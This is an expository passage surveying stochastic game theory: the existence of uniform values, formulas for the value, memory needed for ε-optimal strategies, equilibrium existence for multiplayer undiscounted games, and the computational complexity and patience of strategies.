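The proof starts from the fact that a pair of memoryless strategies is optimal, with values $v_\lambda$, exactly when the strategies' probabilities, the values and $\lambda$ satisfy a finite list of polynomial inequalities. It then uses the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem to eliminate the probabilities, which leaves polynomial conditions on $\lambda$ and $v_\lambda$ alone. A bounded function defined by such conditions has a limit as $\lambda$ tends to 0.

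Bewley and Kohlberg also showed that, as $n$ grows, the values of games with $n$ rounds, measured by the average reward, converge to the same limit. *The asymptotic value in finite stochastic games* (Oliu-Barton, 2013) gives a more elementary proof that the discounted values converge. With infinite action sets, however, the discounted values may fail to converge, even if the sets are compact and the rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the actions.

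### The Mertens–Neyman theorem

Players who do not know the discount factor cannot work out how to play from the limit of the discounted values alone. In the Big Match, a strategy that is optimal for one discount factor does very badly in a much longer game. A number $v(s)$ is the uniform value if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, each player has a single strategy that guarantees $v(s)$ to within $\varepsilon$ in every sufficiently long game. Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a uniform value, equal to the limit of the discounted values. Their strategies are also ε-optimal for the limit average and for every discount factor close enough to 1.

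Player 1 plays as if the game were discounted, but keeps adjusting the discount rate. Assume that all rewards are between 0 and 1. In Renault's version of the strategy, player 1 keeps a score $d_t$ and updates it after each step by

$$d_{t+1} = \max\{\, d_1,\; d_t + r_t - v_{\lambda_t}(s_{t+1}) + 4\varepsilon \,\}.$$

Player 1 computes a discount rate $\lambda_t$ as a decreasing function of the score, then plays an optimal memoryless strategy for that rate in the current state. Rewards above the value of the game lower $\lambda_t$ and make player 1 more patient, while low rewards lead player 1 to give more weight to the near future.

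The proof has to show that player 1 does not collect rewards by drifting into bad states, and does not keep accepting low rewards in the hope of better states. Since player 1 plays optimally for $\lambda_t$, we have

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_t r_t + (1-\lambda_t)\, v_{\lambda_t}(s_{t+1}) \mid h\right] \ge v_{\lambda_t}(s_t)$$

for every history $h$ up to step $t$. So if the reward is below the value of the current state, the next state must be better on average. Changing $\lambda_t$ could upset this inequality. But Bewley and Kohlberg's series limits how fast the values change with $\lambda$, which allows player 1 to adjust $\lambda_t$ slowly enough for the errors to stay small. As a result, the expected value of the current state never falls much below its starting level.

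The same calculation bounds the expected number of steps in which the score is at its minimum $d_1$, however long the game lasts. In all other steps, the score changes by exactly $r_t - v_{\lambda_t}(s_{t+1}) + 4\varepsilon$. The score never ends below its starting point, so player 1's rewards must add up to at least the values of the states visited, minus $4\varepsilon$ per step and a bounded total. For long enough games, Renault derives a lower bound of $v(s_1) - 8\varepsilon$ on player 1's average reward, where $s_1$ is the starting state.

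In the Big Match, this construction gives nearly the same strategy as Blackwell and Ferguson's. The discounted value is 1/2 for every $\lambda$, so we can set $\lambda_t = 1/d_t^2$. At rate $\lambda_t$, the optimal probability of guessing 1 is $\lambda_t/(1+\lambda_t) = 1/(d_t^2 + 1)$. The score rises by a little over half a point after a correct guess and falls by a little under half a point after a wrong one.

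Player 1 has to observe past rewards to use this strategy, whereas an optimal strategy for a discounted game depends only on the current state. In some classes of games, players don't need the history even without discounting. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) lists turn-based games and irreducible games, in which the players cannot prevent play from returning repeatedly to a fixed group of states. The Big Match is neither, because a single guess can decide the payoff forever.

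Neyman also extends the theorem beyond very patient players, to players who value each round no more than the one before but do not know the exact weights. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, if the range of possible weights is narrow enough, one strategy is ε-optimal for all of them. Such a strategy may also have to depend on the history. Past rewards matter, even though they do not affect what can happen next, because a player who has already done well under some of the possible weights can use later rounds to do well under the others.

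### A formula for the value

The Mertens–Neyman theorem shows that the value exists, but doesn't give a formula for it in terms of the rewards and transition probabilities. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2018) gives one by turning the whole game into a family of matrix games.

Suppose that player 1 uses a pure, memoryless strategy $f$ and player 2 uses a pure, memoryless strategy $g$. The game becomes a Markov chain with transition matrix $P_{fg}$ and a reward $r_{fg}$ for each state. The list $u$ of discounted payoffs from each state solves

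$$(I - (1-\lambda) P_{fg})\, u = \lambda\, r_{fg},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. By Cramer's rule, the payoff from the starting state $s$ is a ratio $B_{fg}/C_{fg}$ of two determinants. $C_{fg}$ is the determinant of the matrix on the left, and for $B_{fg}$, the column for $s$ is replaced by $\lambda\, r_{fg}$. For every number $z$, define a matrix $W_\lambda(z)$ with a row for each $f$, a column for each $g$, and the entries

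$$B_{fg} - z\, C_{fg}.$$

The discounted value $v_\lambda(s)$ is the only number $z$ for which the matrix game $W_\lambda(z)$ has value 0. An optimal memoryless strategy for player 1 in the original game has a payoff of at least $v_\lambda(s)$ against every $g$. Determinants are linear in each row, so randomising separately in each state has the same effect as randomising over pure strategies. Since $C_{fg}$ is positive, the corresponding mix of rows therefore earns at least 0 in $W_\lambda(v_\lambda(s))$. By the same argument, player 2 can hold player 1 to at most 0. No other $z$ gives the value 0, because raising $z$ lowers every entry.

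Let $F(z)$ be the limit, possibly infinite, of $\mathrm{val}\,W_\lambda(z)/\lambda^{|S|}$ as $\lambda$ tends to 0, where $|S|$ is the number of states. The value of the undiscounted game is the unique number at which $F$ changes from positive to negative.

Hide-or-run has three states: hiding, home and wet. The two absorbing states contribute a common factor of $\lambda^2$ to all the determinants. Apart from this factor, $W_\lambda(z)$ is:

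| | Wait | Throw |
|---|---|---|
| **Hide** | $-\lambda z$ | $1 - z$ |
| **Run** | $1 - z$ | $-z$ |

For $z$ between 0 and 1, its value is

$$\frac{(1-z)^2 - \lambda z^2}{2 - z + \lambda z}.$$

This is 0 when $1 - z = \sqrt\lambda\, z$, which gives the discounted value $1/(1+\sqrt\lambda)$ again. To find $F(z)$, we divide by the one remaining factor of $\lambda$ and let $\lambda \to 0$. If $z$ is below 1, the result tends to $+\infty$. If $z$ is above 1, the value of the matrix is $1 - z$ for small $\lambda$, so the result tends to $-\infty$. $F(z)$ changes sign at $z = 1$, which is the value of the game.

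Attia and Oliu-Barton use the formula to approximate the value by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it and checking the sign of $F$ at the midpoint. But the matrix can be very large. With ten states and two actions per player in each state, it has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns.

Much of this theory began with absorbing games, which have only one state that is not absorbing. Kohlberg proved in 1974 that the limit value exists in these games, and Mertens and Neyman later extended the result to all finite zero-sum games, according to *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (Solan and Vieille, 2025). Laraki characterised the value of absorbing games in 2010, and Attia and Oliu-Barton later did so for the general case.

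### How much memory does player 1 need?

Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy only needs to store the difference $d$ between the numbers of correct and wrong guesses. But $d$ can take about $n$ different values in the first $n$ rounds, so no finite memory can store it forever. The same is true of the score in Mertens and Neyman's strategy.

How far player 1 can reduce this depends on whether the opponent can see the memory. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) calls memory public if the opponent knows its current state. Memory that a player updates without randomising is always public against an opponent who knows the strategy.

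With finite public memory, player 1 cannot guarantee a positive payoff in the Big Match. If player 1's rules do not depend on the round number, player 2 can pick 0 in every memory state where player 1 guesses 1 with positive probability, and 1 in all other states. If the memory keeps returning to states where player 1 might guess 1, player 1 eventually does so and is wrong. If it stops returning to them, player 1 guesses 0 from then on and is wrong every time. Hansen and colleagues prove the same result for rules that may change from round to round.

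Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman constructed ε-optimal strategies for player 1 in the Big Match that need only finite private memory and the round number. Player 1 updates the memory at random and keeps it hidden, so player 2 cannot tell when player 1 is likely to guess 1.

Their 2025 paper shows that, for any finite two-player zero-sum game and any $\varepsilon > 0$, each player has a strategy that is ε-optimal in all sufficiently long games. With probability close to 1, this strategy uses only on the order of $\log n$ memory states in the first $n$ rounds, for all $n$. The memory can be public, and the player does not need to know the round number.

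The strategy is a version of Mertens and Neyman's with a coarser score. The score can take only the values $M, cM, c^2M, \dots$ for a large $M$ and a factor $c$ slightly above 1, whereas the original score moves in small steps. The coarser score stays the same after most rounds and occasionally moves up or down by one value, with probabilities chosen so that its expected change matches the original's. Computer scientists use a similar method to count a large number of events approximately with little memory.

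This saving requires random updates. In the Big Match, a player who updates the memory deterministically, using the same rule in every round, needs a number of memory states proportional to $n$ to guarantee a positive average. Finite private memory is enough in the Big Match, but it is not known whether it is enough in every finite zero-sum game.

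## Do games with many players have equilibria when the future is not discounted?

Discounted games have equilibria for any number of players, and two-player zero-sum games have a value even without discounting. If the players' goals are not simply opposed and the future is not discounted, ε-equilibria always exist for two players. For three or more, game theorists have proved that ε-equilibria exist in several classes of games, but nobody knows whether they always exist.

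### Undiscounted and uniform equilibrium payoffs

Exact equilibria do not always exist, since the hide-or-run game has none. There are two common ways to define approximate equilibria.

The first applies the definition of an ε-equilibrium to the limit average. A payoff vector is an undiscounted equilibrium payoff if it is the limit of the payoffs of ε-equilibria for this objective as ε tends to 0.

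The second looks at long finite games. Let

$$U_i^n(\sigma, s) = \mathbb{E}^\sigma_s\left[\frac1n \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_{i,t}\right]$$

be player $i$'s expected average reward over the first $n$ steps. A vector $v$ is a uniform equilibrium payoff if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there are a profile $\sigma$ and a number $n_0$ such that

$$U_i^n(\sigma, s) \ge v_i(s) - \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad U_i^n((\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}), s) \le v_i(s) + \varepsilon$$

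for every $n \ge n_0$, every player $i$, every state $s$ and every strategy $\sigma_i'$. The same profile has to work for all long games, so the players do not need to know how long theirs will last. It also works for all discount factors close enough to 1, because a discounted payoff (multiplied by $1-\gamma$) is a weighted average of the $n$-step averages, as Neyman points out.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose that both players cooperate until someone defects, and then both defect forever. Cooperation earns each player 3 per round. In a game of $n$ rounds, a player gains most by defecting only in the last round, which raises that player's average payoff by $2/n$. This gain shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so (3, 3) is a uniform equilibrium payoff. Yet in every exact equilibrium of the game with a known number of rounds, both players defect throughout and average 1.

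A profile can be an equilibrium for the limit average without being close to an equilibrium in long finite games. Suppose player 2 decides at every step whether player 1 receives 1 or 0, and player 2 always receives 0. Player 1 has a button that does nothing by itself. Player 2 gives player 1 0 at each step until player 1 first presses the button. If that happens in step $k$, player 2 gives 1 in each of the next $k^2$ steps and 0 from then on. Player 1's limit average is 0 in every case, so never pressing is a best response. But in a game of 90 steps, pressing the button in step 9 gives player 1 an average of 0.9, and longer games allow even higher averages.

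The two definitions agree for absorbing games (games with only one non-absorbing state) in which players receive nothing before absorption and a payoff of at least 0 in every step from then on. In these games, the expected average over $n$ steps never falls as $n$ grows, and it converges to the undiscounted payoff. A deviation therefore never earns more in a finite game than in the limit, as Solan and Vieille observe.

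### A three-player game where the limit fails

One way to look for an undiscounted equilibrium is to take a memoryless equilibrium for each discount factor $\gamma$ and let $\gamma$ tend to 1. This works in irreducible games because long-run averages change continuously with the players' memoryless strategies. In other games it can fail, because the payoffs can jump in the limit if the probability of leaving a state falls to 0.

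Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze published a three-player example in 1997, which Solan (2003), in *Uniform Equilibrium*, works through. At every step, each player continues or quits. If all three continue, they get nothing and play another step. Once anyone quits, the game ends with these payoffs:

| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only player 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Only player 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
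| Only player 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The players are arranged symmetrically in a circle. Each player wants the player before them to quit, because they then get 3, and fears that the player after them will quit, because they then get 0.

With discounting, there is an equilibrium in which each player quits with the same probability $x$ at every step. Quitting earns $1 - x$, because it pays 1 unless the player before also quits. Continuing must earn the same, so

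$$1 - x = 3x(1-x) + x^2 + \gamma(1-x)^3.$$

The solution is $x \approx 0.074$ for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $x \approx 0.0096$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. As $\gamma$ tends to 1, $x$ tends to 0 and each player's payoff tends to 1. But in the limit nobody ever quits, so all three players get 0, although each could get 1 by quitting.

Keeping $x$ small but positive does not give an equilibrium either. Each player is then almost equally likely to be the one who quits, so the expected payoff without discounting is about $(1 + 3 + 0)/3 = 4/3$. A player who never quits gets 3 or 0 with nearly equal chances, or about 3/2 on average. In the discounted game, the long wait cancels out this advantage.

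Even when undiscounted equilibria exist, discounted ones may be a poor guide to them. Vieille (2000), in *Two-Player Stochastic Games I*, notes that Sylvain Sorin modified the Big Match to create a game whose undiscounted equilibrium payoffs are disconnected from the limits of its discounted equilibrium payoffs.

### An equilibrium in which the players take turns

The three-player game has no memoryless equilibrium at all without discounting. Suppose first that the players quit with positive probabilities $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ at each step. Player 1 earns $1 - x_3$ by quitting, and by never quitting earns

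$$\frac{x_3(3 - 2x_2)}{x_2 + x_3 - x_2 x_3}.$$

Player 1 is willing to quit only if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which requires $x_2 \ge 2x_3$. By symmetry, $x_3 \ge 2x_1$ and $x_1 \ge 2x_2$. Together these give $x_2 \ge 8x_2$, which is impossible.

If only players 1 and 2 ever quit, player 1 should quit immediately, because quitting always gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and waiting risks getting 0. Player 2 should then let player 1 quit alone, which gives player 2 a payoff of 3. If only player 1 ever quits, player 3 gets 0 but would get 1 by quitting in the first step. The other cases are the same by symmetry, except the one where nobody quits. Flesch and colleagues proved the stronger result that for small enough ε there is no memoryless ε-equilibrium either.

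The game does have an equilibrium in which the players use a little memory. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 in the first step while the others continue. If the game goes on, player 2 does the same in the second step and player 3 in the third, and then the cycle repeats. The player who eventually quits is player 1 with probability 4/7, player 2 with probability 2/7 and player 3 with probability 1/7, so the expected payoffs are (1, 2, 1).

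If player 1 doesn't quit in the first step, player 2 is next in line and the expected payoffs become (1, 1, 2). Here is what each player can expect in the first step:

| | From quitting | From continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Player 3 | 1 | 1 |

No one gains by deviating in this step, and the later steps are the same with the roles rotated. A player who deviates forever cannot keep the game going, since the other two still quit in their turns. The strategies therefore form an exact equilibrium.

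Solan explains the cycle geometrically. When only one player quits, the three payoffs add up to 4, so the expected payoffs lie in a triangle with corners (1, 3, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (3, 0, 1). A player who randomises must expect a payoff of exactly 1 whether or not the game continues. As the players take turns, the expected payoffs move from (1, 2, 1) to (1, 1, 2), then to (2, 1, 1), and then back to (1, 2, 1). These three points are the corners of a smaller triangle, and every point on its edges is an equilibrium payoff.

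### Threats of punishment

Unlike the cyclic equilibrium, most of the other constructions rely on threats. The players agree on a plan, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that player's payoff as low as they can from then on.

Player $i$'s punishment level, usually called the minmax value, is the infimum over the other players' strategies of the most that player $i$ can earn against them. With two players, it is the value of a zero-sum game, and the Mertens–Neyman theorem gives the punisher's strategy. With more players, it still exists, but the punishers must randomise independently. A threat can support a plan only if the plan gives every player at least about this much throughout the game, because a player who comes to expect less than that loses nothing by deviating.

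The method is simplest in turn-based games. Let $v_i(s)$ be the value, for player $i$, of the zero-sum game from $s$ against everyone else. Both sides of that game have pure, memoryless optimal strategies. If each player follows their optimal strategy from their own zero-sum game, player $i$ gets at least $v_i(s)$ from every state $s$. Because these strategies are pure, the other players notice any deviation by player $i$ at once and can limit player $i$'s payoff to $v_i(s')$ from the next state $s'$. No action of player $i$ in $s$ makes the expected value of $v_i(s')$ exceed $v_i(s)$, so player $i$ gains nothing by deviating. Every finite turn-based game therefore has an exact equilibrium for the limit average. Neyman credits the existence of uniform equilibrium payoffs in these games to Thuijsman and Raghavan (1997).

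When the plan calls for a player to randomise, a single action may not show whether the player is following it, but the other players can check how often each action is played. A fair coin tossed 10,000 times lands heads between 48% and 52% of the time with probability above 99.99%, so a player whose share of heads is outside this range is almost certainly not tossing a fair coin. Players who use such tests occasionally punish someone who followed the plan, which is one reason these constructions give ε-equilibria rather than exact ones.

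### Two players

Vrieze and Thuijsman proved in *On Equilibria in Repeated Games with Absorbing States* (1989) that every two-player absorbing game has an undiscounted equilibrium payoff. The proof starts from the limit of discounted equilibria and modifies it when it is not an undiscounted equilibrium.

Let $(x_\gamma, y_\gamma)$ be memoryless equilibria for a sequence of discount factors tending to 1, such that the strategies converge to some $(x, y)$ and the payoffs, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, converge to $(g_1, g_2)$. Each $g_i$ is at least player $i$'s punishment level. If $(x, y)$ eventually leads to absorption, its payoffs are $(g_1, g_2)$, and the players can follow it. They can also follow it if it stays in the non-absorbing state forever but pays each player $i$ at least $g_i$ per step. In both cases, threats of punishment deter deviations that would otherwise be profitable.

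In the remaining case, $(x, y)$ stays forever and gives some player, say player 1, less than $g_1$. For $\gamma$ close to 1, every action used in $x$ is also used in $x_\gamma$, so $x$ is another best response to $y_\gamma$ and gives player 1 a payoff of about $g_1$. Staying gives player 1 less, so the difference must come from rare actions of player 2 that end the game. Player 2 uses these actions in the discounted equilibria, so each of them gives player 2 exactly $g_2$ in the limit. At least one of them gives player 1 more than $g_1$.

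The players therefore follow $(x, y)$, except that player 2 takes this action with a small probability at each step. Player 2 might prefer to stay forever, so player 1 threatens to punish player 2 if the game has not ended after a long time.

*Recursive Repeated Games with Absorbing States* (Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, 1996) proves that every two-player absorbing game that pays nothing before absorption has a memoryless ε-equilibrium, which does not rely on threats. It also shows that this result does not extend to games with more than one non-absorbing state or more than two players.

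In two papers published in 2000, Vieille extended the existence result to all finite two-player games. The first paper reduces the problem to recursive games in which player 2's absorbing payoffs are positive and player 2 can force absorption by giving every action positive probability. The second solves these games by restricting the players' strategies, finding equilibria under the restriction, and then relaxing it step by step.

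### More players

Solan proved in 1999 that every three-player absorbing game has a uniform equilibrium payoff. The proof again takes limits of discounted equilibria, but in a modified game where each player's reward for staying is capped at that player's punishment level. If the players stay forever under the limit profile and the capped rewards make up the whole limit payoff, the true rewards are at least as high, so the players can stay with the help of threats. Otherwise, leaving must give every player at least the limit payoff, because staying gives no more than the punishment level. The players can then leave either in turns, as in the three-player example, or through a suitable mix of exits.

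In all the equilibria constructed before Solan and Vieille's work, the players stay close to one memoryless profile, stray from it with small probability, and punish anyone who fails a statistical test. They found a four-player game in which no equilibrium payoff comes from strategies of this form.

In a quitting game, each player can only continue or quit. Nobody receives a payoff while all continue, and the game ends as soon as anyone quits. A 2001 paper proved that ε-equilibria exist in every quitting game where a player who quits alone gets 1 and a player who quits together with others gets at most 1. The players can follow a repeating cycle, but it may have to become longer as ε shrinks.

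The proof works backwards in time. Suppose the players expect payoffs $w$ if nobody quits in the current step, and at least one of them expects no more than 1. Then the one-step game has an approximate equilibrium in which someone quits with probability at least ε. If the only exact equilibrium is for everyone to continue, that player must expect exactly 1. The player is then indifferent between quitting and continuing, and can quit with probability ε without changing the others' payoffs much. At least one player again receives no more than 1 in the resulting payoffs, so the argument can be repeated. A compactness argument then produces an infinite sequence of payoff vectors, each resulting from the next.

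A player may gain a little by deviating at each step, and these gains could add up over many steps. Solan and Vieille show that either the gains do not add up, or some player can give everyone a payoff of at least 1 by quitting alone. In the second case, that player quits with a small probability at every step.

### Equilibria with signals

The existence problem becomes easier if a device can send the players private random signals, as the referee does in a correlated equilibrium.

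In the three-player game above, suppose a device picks one player at random and sends that player a private message to quit. The player who receives the message gets 1 by obeying. A player who receives no message expects $(3 + 0)/2 = 3/2$ from continuing and $(1 + 0)/2 = 1/2$ from quitting, and so continues. If nobody quits, the device reveals whom it had picked, and the next player around the circle quits immediately. The picked player then gets at most 1, and so gains nothing by disobeying. Each player's expected payoff is 4/3, which is more than players 1 and 3 get in the cyclic equilibrium.

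The message has to be private because if player 3 knew that player 1 was about to quit, player 3 would quit as well and get 1 instead of 0.

Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every finite stochastic game, with any number of players, has a uniform equilibrium payoff if a correlation device can send the players private signals at every step. The device bases its signals only on its own earlier ones, without observing the play, and players punish only those who disobey its signals. *Acceptable Strategy Profiles in Stochastic Games* (2016) describes the central step of the proof as an application of Mertens and Neyman's method to many players. Game theorists call an equilibrium with such a device an extensive-form correlated equilibrium. In an ordinary correlated equilibrium, the device sends signals only once, before play begins. Solan and Vohra proved in 2002 that this single round of signals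 is enough for an equilibrium payoff to exist in absorbing games.

A weaker device sends all players the same random number at each step. An equilibrium that uses these public signals is called a sunspot equilibrium. Solan and Solan proved that every quitting game has a sunspot ε-equilibrium for every $\varepsilon > 0$. At each step, the past signals determine which one player may quit, and that player quits with only a small probability, so the others have little reason to quit first.

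Sometimes the players can produce the public signals themselves. Suppose two players each have two ways to continue and choose between them with equal probability. Whether their choices match is then a fair coin toss that everyone can see and neither player can bias alone. Solan (2018), in *Sunspot Equilibrium in Positive Recursive General Quitting Games*, studies quitting games in which no payoff is negative and players may have several ways to continue. If at least two players each have more than one, the game has a uniform equilibrium payoff even without a device that sends public signals.

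### The 2025 theorem on absorbing games

In their December 2025 paper, Solan and Vieille prove that equilibria exist in another large class of games with any number of players. These are positive recursive absorbing games, where players receive nothing before absorption and a positive payoff afterwards. The games must also satisfy a condition on the joint actions that are certain to keep the game going.

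Two of these joint actions are linked if they differ in only one player's action. These links divide the joint actions into connected groups, called components. A component is rectangular if it consists of all combinations of actions from some set for player 1, some set for player 2, and so on. A quitting game continues only if every player chooses to continue, so its single component contains just one joint action and is rectangular.

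For a non-rectangular example, suppose that the game ends if player 3 acts, or if players 1 and 2 act at the same time. While player 3 waits, the outcomes are:

| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 waits** | Game continues | Game continues |
| **Player 1 acts** | Game continues | Game ends |

The three cells in which the game continues form an L-shape, so any rectangle containing them also contains the fourth. When everyone is waiting, players 1 and 2 have a joint exit: they can end the game together, but neither can end it alone. A component is non-rectangular exactly when it has a joint exit somewhere.

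By the theorem, every positive recursive absorbing game without a rectangular component has an undiscounted equilibrium payoff. In these games, an undiscounted equilibrium payoff is also a uniform equilibrium payoff.

Joint exits help because the players can monitor them. If players 1 and 2 each act with probability 0.01 per step, and the game ends when they act in the same step, it lasts about 10,000 steps on average. By then each has acted about 100 times, which is enough for the others to check the frequency. When a player can end the game alone, it ends the first time that player acts, so the others cannot check the probability and the player must be willing to exit without being monitored.

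The proof again works backwards, from payoffs $w$ that the players expect if the game survives the current block of steps. Three cases can arise:

- In every way of staying, some player would rather leave alone than wait for $w$. Any equilibrium of the one-step game then ends the game with positive probability, and the players use one.
- In some way of staying, nobody prefers to leave alone, but one player is indifferent. That player leaves with a small probability.
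- Otherwise, there is a way of staying in which everyone strictly prefers $w$ to leaving alone. Because no component is rectangular, the players can find one that also has a joint exit, and they use it for a while.

Chaining enough of these blocks together makes absorption almost certain, and the total error stays small. If some joint exit gives every player at least as much as exiting alone would, the players can use that exit throughout instead of the chain.

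The theorem does not cover quitting games, and it has not yet been combined with the earlier results that rely on players having extra ways to continue. It also doesn't extend directly to negative payoffs, because the best payoff a player can get by leaving alone may then be lower than the payoff from being punished. In a companion paper, Solan and Vieille show that with public signals, every positive recursive game has an undiscounted equilibrium payoff, even with many non-absorbing states.

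### Exact equilibria for reachability and terminal rewards

Papers on verification often give players rewards only in terminal states, or let each player try to reach a target. Whether such games have exact equilibria depends on the class:

| Class of game | What exists |
|---|---|
| Fixed number of steps | An exact equilibrium, found by working backwards from the last step |
| Stopping games | An exact, memoryless equilibrium |
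| Turn-based games | An exact equilibrium, supported by threats |
| Two players who act simultaneously | An ε-equilibrium for every $\varepsilon > 0$, but not always an exact one |
| Three players, one non-absorbing state | An ε-equilibrium for every $\varepsilon > 0$, but not always an exact one |
| Three or more players in general | Unknown |

The result for stopping games, which are sure to end, follows from the proof for discounted games. The equilibrium for turn-based games may include threats that the punishers would not want to carry out. For turn-based games with positive terminal rewards, *Borel Games with Lower-Semi-Continuous Payoffs* (2009) cites a 2008 proof that ε-equilibria without such threats exist.

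Not every stochastic game has a Nash equilibrium, and hide-or-run is one that doesn't. Henzinger and Thejaswini write without qualification in their introduction that Nash equilibria "are known to exist in stochastic games", but this is true of the stopping games they study. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also restrict their algorithms to a variant of stopping games.

Reachability objectives do not make the general question easier. In the three-player quitting game, we can divide all payoffs by 3 and let chance decide whose targets the game reaches once someone quits. The payoffs (1, 3, 0) become probabilities of 1/3, 1 and 0. Each player now maximises the probability of reaching a target, and the game still has no memoryless ε-equilibrium for small ε. The same conversion works for every positive recursive game, so a general existence proof for reachability would also cover all of those games.

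### The case of three or more players

As of November 2026, no one has proved that every finite game with three or more players has a uniform equilibrium payoff, and no one has found a counterexample. Neyman calls the question "a foundational open problem in game theory".

The latest progress concerns games in which each player decides when to stop and the payoffs change over time with random events that everyone observes. (The literature calls these stopping games too, although they need not end.) A quitting game is the special case with constant payoffs and no random events. *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz, 2026) proves that such games always have ε-equilibria when there are three players and the payoffs are integrable. It proves the same for more players if the random events always leave enough uncertainty about the future,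 as when everyone sees a new coin toss at each step. The players can then use these events in place of the public signals of a sunspot equilibrium. The paper leaves open whether ε-equilibria exist for four or more players without such events.

In 2005, Laraki, Solan and Vieille described a three-player game in continuous time that has no ε-equilibrium for small ε, even though its payoffs do not change over time. The counterexample does not carry over to games played in separate steps, where Simon and colleagues' theorem covers all three-player cases.

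## How hard is it to compute values and equilibria?

A proof that values or equilibria exist does not always provide a fast way to find them. An algorithm is polynomial if its running time is at most a fixed power of the length of its input. For a CSG, the input is the full transition table, with every probability written as a fraction in binary.

### Three questions about the value

Asadi and Chatterjee distinguish three problems for two-player zero-sum games. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon > 0$ are part of the input.

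- Decision problem: is $\mathrm{val}(s) \ge \alpha$?
- Gap problem: is $\mathrm{val}(s)$ at least $\alpha + \varepsilon$ or at most $\alpha - \varepsilon$, if we know that one of these is true?
- Approximation problem: find a number within $\varepsilon$ of $\mathrm{val}(s)$ for every state $s$.

The last two are closely related. An approximation within $\varepsilon/2$ is enough to answer the gap question, and if we can answer gap questions, we can approximate the value by repeatedly halving an interval.

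The decision problem is harder because the value can be irrational and extremely close to $\alpha$. Even sums of square roots can be hard to compare. $\sqrt{10} + \sqrt{11} \approx 6.4789$ and $\sqrt5 + \sqrt{18} \approx 6.4787$ differ only in the fourth decimal place, and longer sums can be much closer. The SQRT-SUM problem asks whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers is at most a given whole number, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 2008 that deciding the value of a concurrent reachability game is at least as hard as SQRT-SUM.

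A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. For turn-based reachability games, deciding whether the value is at least $\alpha$ is in both classes. A pure, memoryless optimal strategy for player 1 certifies a "yes" answer, because fixing that strategy leaves an MDP for player 2, which a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. A "no" answer can be certified in the same way with a strategy for player 2.

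In concurrent games, the natural certificate is an ε-optimal memoryless strategy. In 2004, Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński used such certificates to claim that the gap problem for reachability is in NP ∩ coNP for every fixed ε. Etessami and Yannakakis pointed out in 2008 that the proof was wrong. A year later, Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen showed that these strategies can be too long to write down.

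### Patience

The patience of a memoryless strategy is 1 divided by the smallest positive probability it uses. In hide-or-run, a strategy that runs with probability 0.01 wins with probability at least 0.99 and has patience 100.

The patience grows extremely fast when several such games are put in a row. Suppose player 1 has to get past $n$ hills, with one round of hide-or-run at each. Player 1 moves on to the next hill by running while player 2 waits or by hiding while player 2 throws. If player 1 hides and player 2 waits, player 1 goes back to the first hill. If player 1 runs and player 2 throws, player 1 loses.

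Let $p_i$ be the probability that player 1 runs at hill $i$. Every $p_i$ must be positive, since otherwise player 2 could always wait and player 1 would never get past hill $i$. Now suppose that player 2 throws only at hill $i$. Each time player 1 gets there, player 1 loses with probability $p_i$ and passes all the remaining hills without going back with probability $(1-p_i)\,p_{i+1} \cdots p_n$. To win with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, player 1 therefore needs

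$$\frac{p_i}{(1-p_i)\,p_{i+1} \cdots p_n} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the right-hand side is $1/99$. So $p_n$ is below $1/99$, $p_{n-1}$ is below $1/99^2$, $p_{n-2}$ is below $1/99^4$, and the exponent doubles with each earlier hill. With seven hills, $p_1$ is below $1/99^{64}$, which is less than $10^{-127}$. If player 2 always waits, player 1 needs more than $10^{253}$ attempts on average to get past all seven.

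Player 1 can still win with probability arbitrarily close to 1 by setting $p_i = \eta^{2^{n-i}}$ for a small enough $\eta$, so the value of the game is 1. But any memoryless strategy that wins with probability 0.99 has patience above $99^{2^{n-1}}$, which is doubly exponential in $n$. The number of digits needed to write $p_1$ as an ordinary fraction doubles with every extra hill, while the description of the game grows only in proportion to $n$.

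*Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (2015) proves a tight doubly exponential bound on patience for both players in two-player zero-sum reachability games. Even with a single non-absorbing state, the patience may have to be exponential in the number of actions. The paper also shows that in games with more players, ε-equilibria can require doubly exponential patience if even one player wants to reach a target. If all players only want to avoid certain states, exponential patience is enough.

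### Short certificates for approximate values

Frederiksen and Miltersen avoided the length problem in 2013 by writing probabilities in floating-point form, as $m \cdot 2^{x}$ with the exponent $x$ in binary. The exponent of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, for instance, needs only about 20 binary digits. Near-optimal strategies for reachability then have polynomial length, but checking one still required an NP oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question in one step. Later work extended the method to limit averages.

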